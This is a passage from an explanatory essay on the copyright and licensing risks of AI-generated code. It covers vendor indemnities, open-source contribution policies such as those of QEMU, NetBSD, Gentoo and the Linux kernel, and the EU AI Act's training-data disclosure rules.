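With the law this unsettled, vendors offer their customers an indemnity, which is a promise to bear someone else's legal costs. If the author of the GPL parser sues the firm, the vendor takes over the defense and pays the settlement or damages. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced such promises for paying business customers in 2023 and early 2024. Vendors revise their terms, so the firm needs to read the version in its own contract, but these were the main points:

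| Vendor | What the promise covered | Conditions and exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Copyright claims over its Copilot products and their output | The customer must keep the built-in filters on and must not try to generate infringing material |
| Google | Claims over Google's training data and, for listed products, over output | The customer must not set out to infringe and must use the available tools for citing sources |
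| OpenAI | Claims over output from ChatGPT Enterprise and the developer interface | No cover if the customer should have known of the infringement, switched off filters, or changed the output or combined it with other products |
| Anthropic | Claims over paid use, including the training data, and over authorized output | No cover for the customer's own inputs, changes or combinations, for infringement it should have known about, or for patents |

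Copilot's filters include one that blocks code matching public code. The coding agent lacks that filter, so a firm that uses the agent should ask whether its indemnity still applies. Microsoft's conditions for OpenAI models on Azure allowed a customer to have matching code flagged instead of blocked, if the customer followed the cited license. This condition tied the indemnity payment to license compliance, but only for code in the index.

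The exclusions for changes and combinations could cause the firm more trouble. Its programmers will edit the parser and build it into a larger product. If the parser contains GPL code, combining them also extends the license to the whole product, so a vendor might argue that the combination caused the claim. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the exclusion's exact wording.

Checking the code can also affect the cover. If the firm scans its parser, finds a long match with a GPL project and ships the parser anyway, it can hardly claim later that it had no reason to suspect infringement.

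An indemnity also doesn't solve every problem. A court may order the firm to stop selling the product, and the firm then has to replace the parser, no matter who pays the damages. If a customer discovers that the firm broke its promise of "no GPL code", the complaint is about breach of contract, which an indemnity against copyright claims wouldn't ordinarily cover.

An indemnity does meet one of the conditions for a credible promise, because the vendor loses something if it has to pay. But it loses only when a copyright owner notices the copy and sues. Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains a passage of GPL code, that one such passage in a million leads to a lawsuit, and that each lawsuit costs the vendor $1 million. The expected cost per answer is

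0.001 × 0.000001 × $1,000,000 = $0.001,

or a tenth of a cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a vendor could afford to insure every answer while its model broke the firm's condition thousands of times a day. The lawyer can take an indemnity as a sign that the vendor expects few expensive lawsuits. It is no evidence of where the code came from.

### What open-source projects ask of contributors

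Open-source projects often have no vendor behind them and little money for lawyers, so they rely on their contributors' word. Linux developers have used the Developer Certificate of Origin since 2004. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change. The line certifies, though not under oath, that they wrote the code and have the right to submit it, or that it builds on earlier work which, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable license. Many other projects have adopted the certificate.

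The certificate works because people usually know whether they copied something. A contributor who used a model may not know whether the model's code came from a GPL-licensed parser, so even an honest signature gives little assurance.

In June 2025, QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, published a policy of declining contributions believed to contain AI-generated content. Its maintainers reasoned that contributors must understand the license status of what they submit, and that nobody can do so for a model's output while the law is unsettled. They also said that even a model trained only on open-source code would have learned from code whose licenses aren't all compatible with QEMU's. Contributors could still use AI for research or debugging, as long as none of its output went into the code.

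In May 2024, NetBSD, a free operating system under permissive licenses, changed its rules to presume that code from a language model is "tainted", its word for code with doubtful origins. Contributors need written approval from the project's core team before committing such code. They have to overcome the presumption against it, which reverses the burden of proof that applies in court. The presumption makes sense for NetBSD, which has kept most of its code free of copyleft conditions and has more to lose from a stray GPL file.

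Gentoo, a Linux distribution, had banned AI-assisted contributions a month earlier. Its council was worried about copyright, poor code that wastes reviewers' time, and the ethics of how companies build and run the models. It said it could revisit the ban for a tool that doesn't raise these concerns. The ban covers work on Gentoo itself and not the outside software it packages, so it wouldn't keep out a program like the rewritten chardet.

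The Linux kernel project accepts AI-assisted code and asks contributors to disclose it in an "Assisted-by" line that names the tool and the model version. An AI agent may not add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a person can make the legal certification. That person has to review the code, check that its license is compatible and take responsibility for it. The kernel is under version 2 of the GPL, so a copied GPL function may cause less trouble there than in NetBSD. Copied Apache 2.0 code could cause more trouble, since the Free Software Foundation considers that license incompatible with version 2 of the GPL.

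A ban is clearer than disclosure, but both depend on contributors' honesty because maintainers can't reliably recognize AI-written code. A ban also gives contributors who use a model a reason to hide it. Disclosure is more useful if a problem is discovered later. If somebody shows that a certain model reproduces a GPL parser, the kernel's maintainers can search their history for that model's name and check the changes it helped write, though they will miss any changes whose authors didn't disclose the model.

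Copyleft projects have another reason for caution. The FSFE explains that code written entirely by a model may have no copyright, because the law in most places recognizes only human authors. Without copyright, nobody can attach license terms to the code. A project could then publish a large AI-written component under the GPL and find that anyone may take it without following the GPL. The US Copyright Office and most EU governments allow for protection where a person made a significant creative contribution, so a contributor who wrote or substantially reworked part of the code is in a better position.

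### What the EU makes developers disclose

The rules described so far put the burden on people who use a model or accept its code. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

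The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. In it, the developer names the large public datasets it used and describes its other sources, such as licensed collections, user data and synthetic data. The developer also lists the top 10% of the web domains it gathered material from, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies can list fewer. The developer reports the amount of text in broad bands, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

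This is of little use to someone checking a single license. All the code that a developer collected from GitHub could appear as one domain name, however many GPL projects it included. A parser on its author's own small website would probably fall below the cutoff and be left out. The template doesn't require a breakdown by license or a list of files. The summary helps most when it names a public dataset such as The Stack v2, because the firm can then search that dataset. The firm could refute a claim that GPL code was excluded from training by finding a GPL file there, but it couldn't confirm the claim, because the rest of the training data would still be secret.

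The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, explains the copyright duty in more detail. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused. In its copyright chapter, signatories commit not to bypass paywalls or similar barriers when collecting data, to avoid known piracy sites and to obey machine-readable refusals such as robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should leave alone. They also promise safeguards against infringing output, though the chapter sets no maximum rate of copying.

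A developer could follow the whole chapter and still train on every public GPL project, because EU law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right to refuse. The GPL contains no such reservation, and a programmer who publishes on GitHub doesn't control GitHub's robots.txt. Following the chapter wouldn't protect the developer in a copyright case either, at least in Munich, where the court in the Suno case held that meeting the Article 53 duties is no defense, as Bristows reports.

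The chapter does require developers who signed it to name a contact for copyright holders and deal with their complaints within a reasonable time. The author of the GPL parser could therefore complain to a developer, but the chapter doesn't oblige the developer to tell her whether her parser was in the training data.
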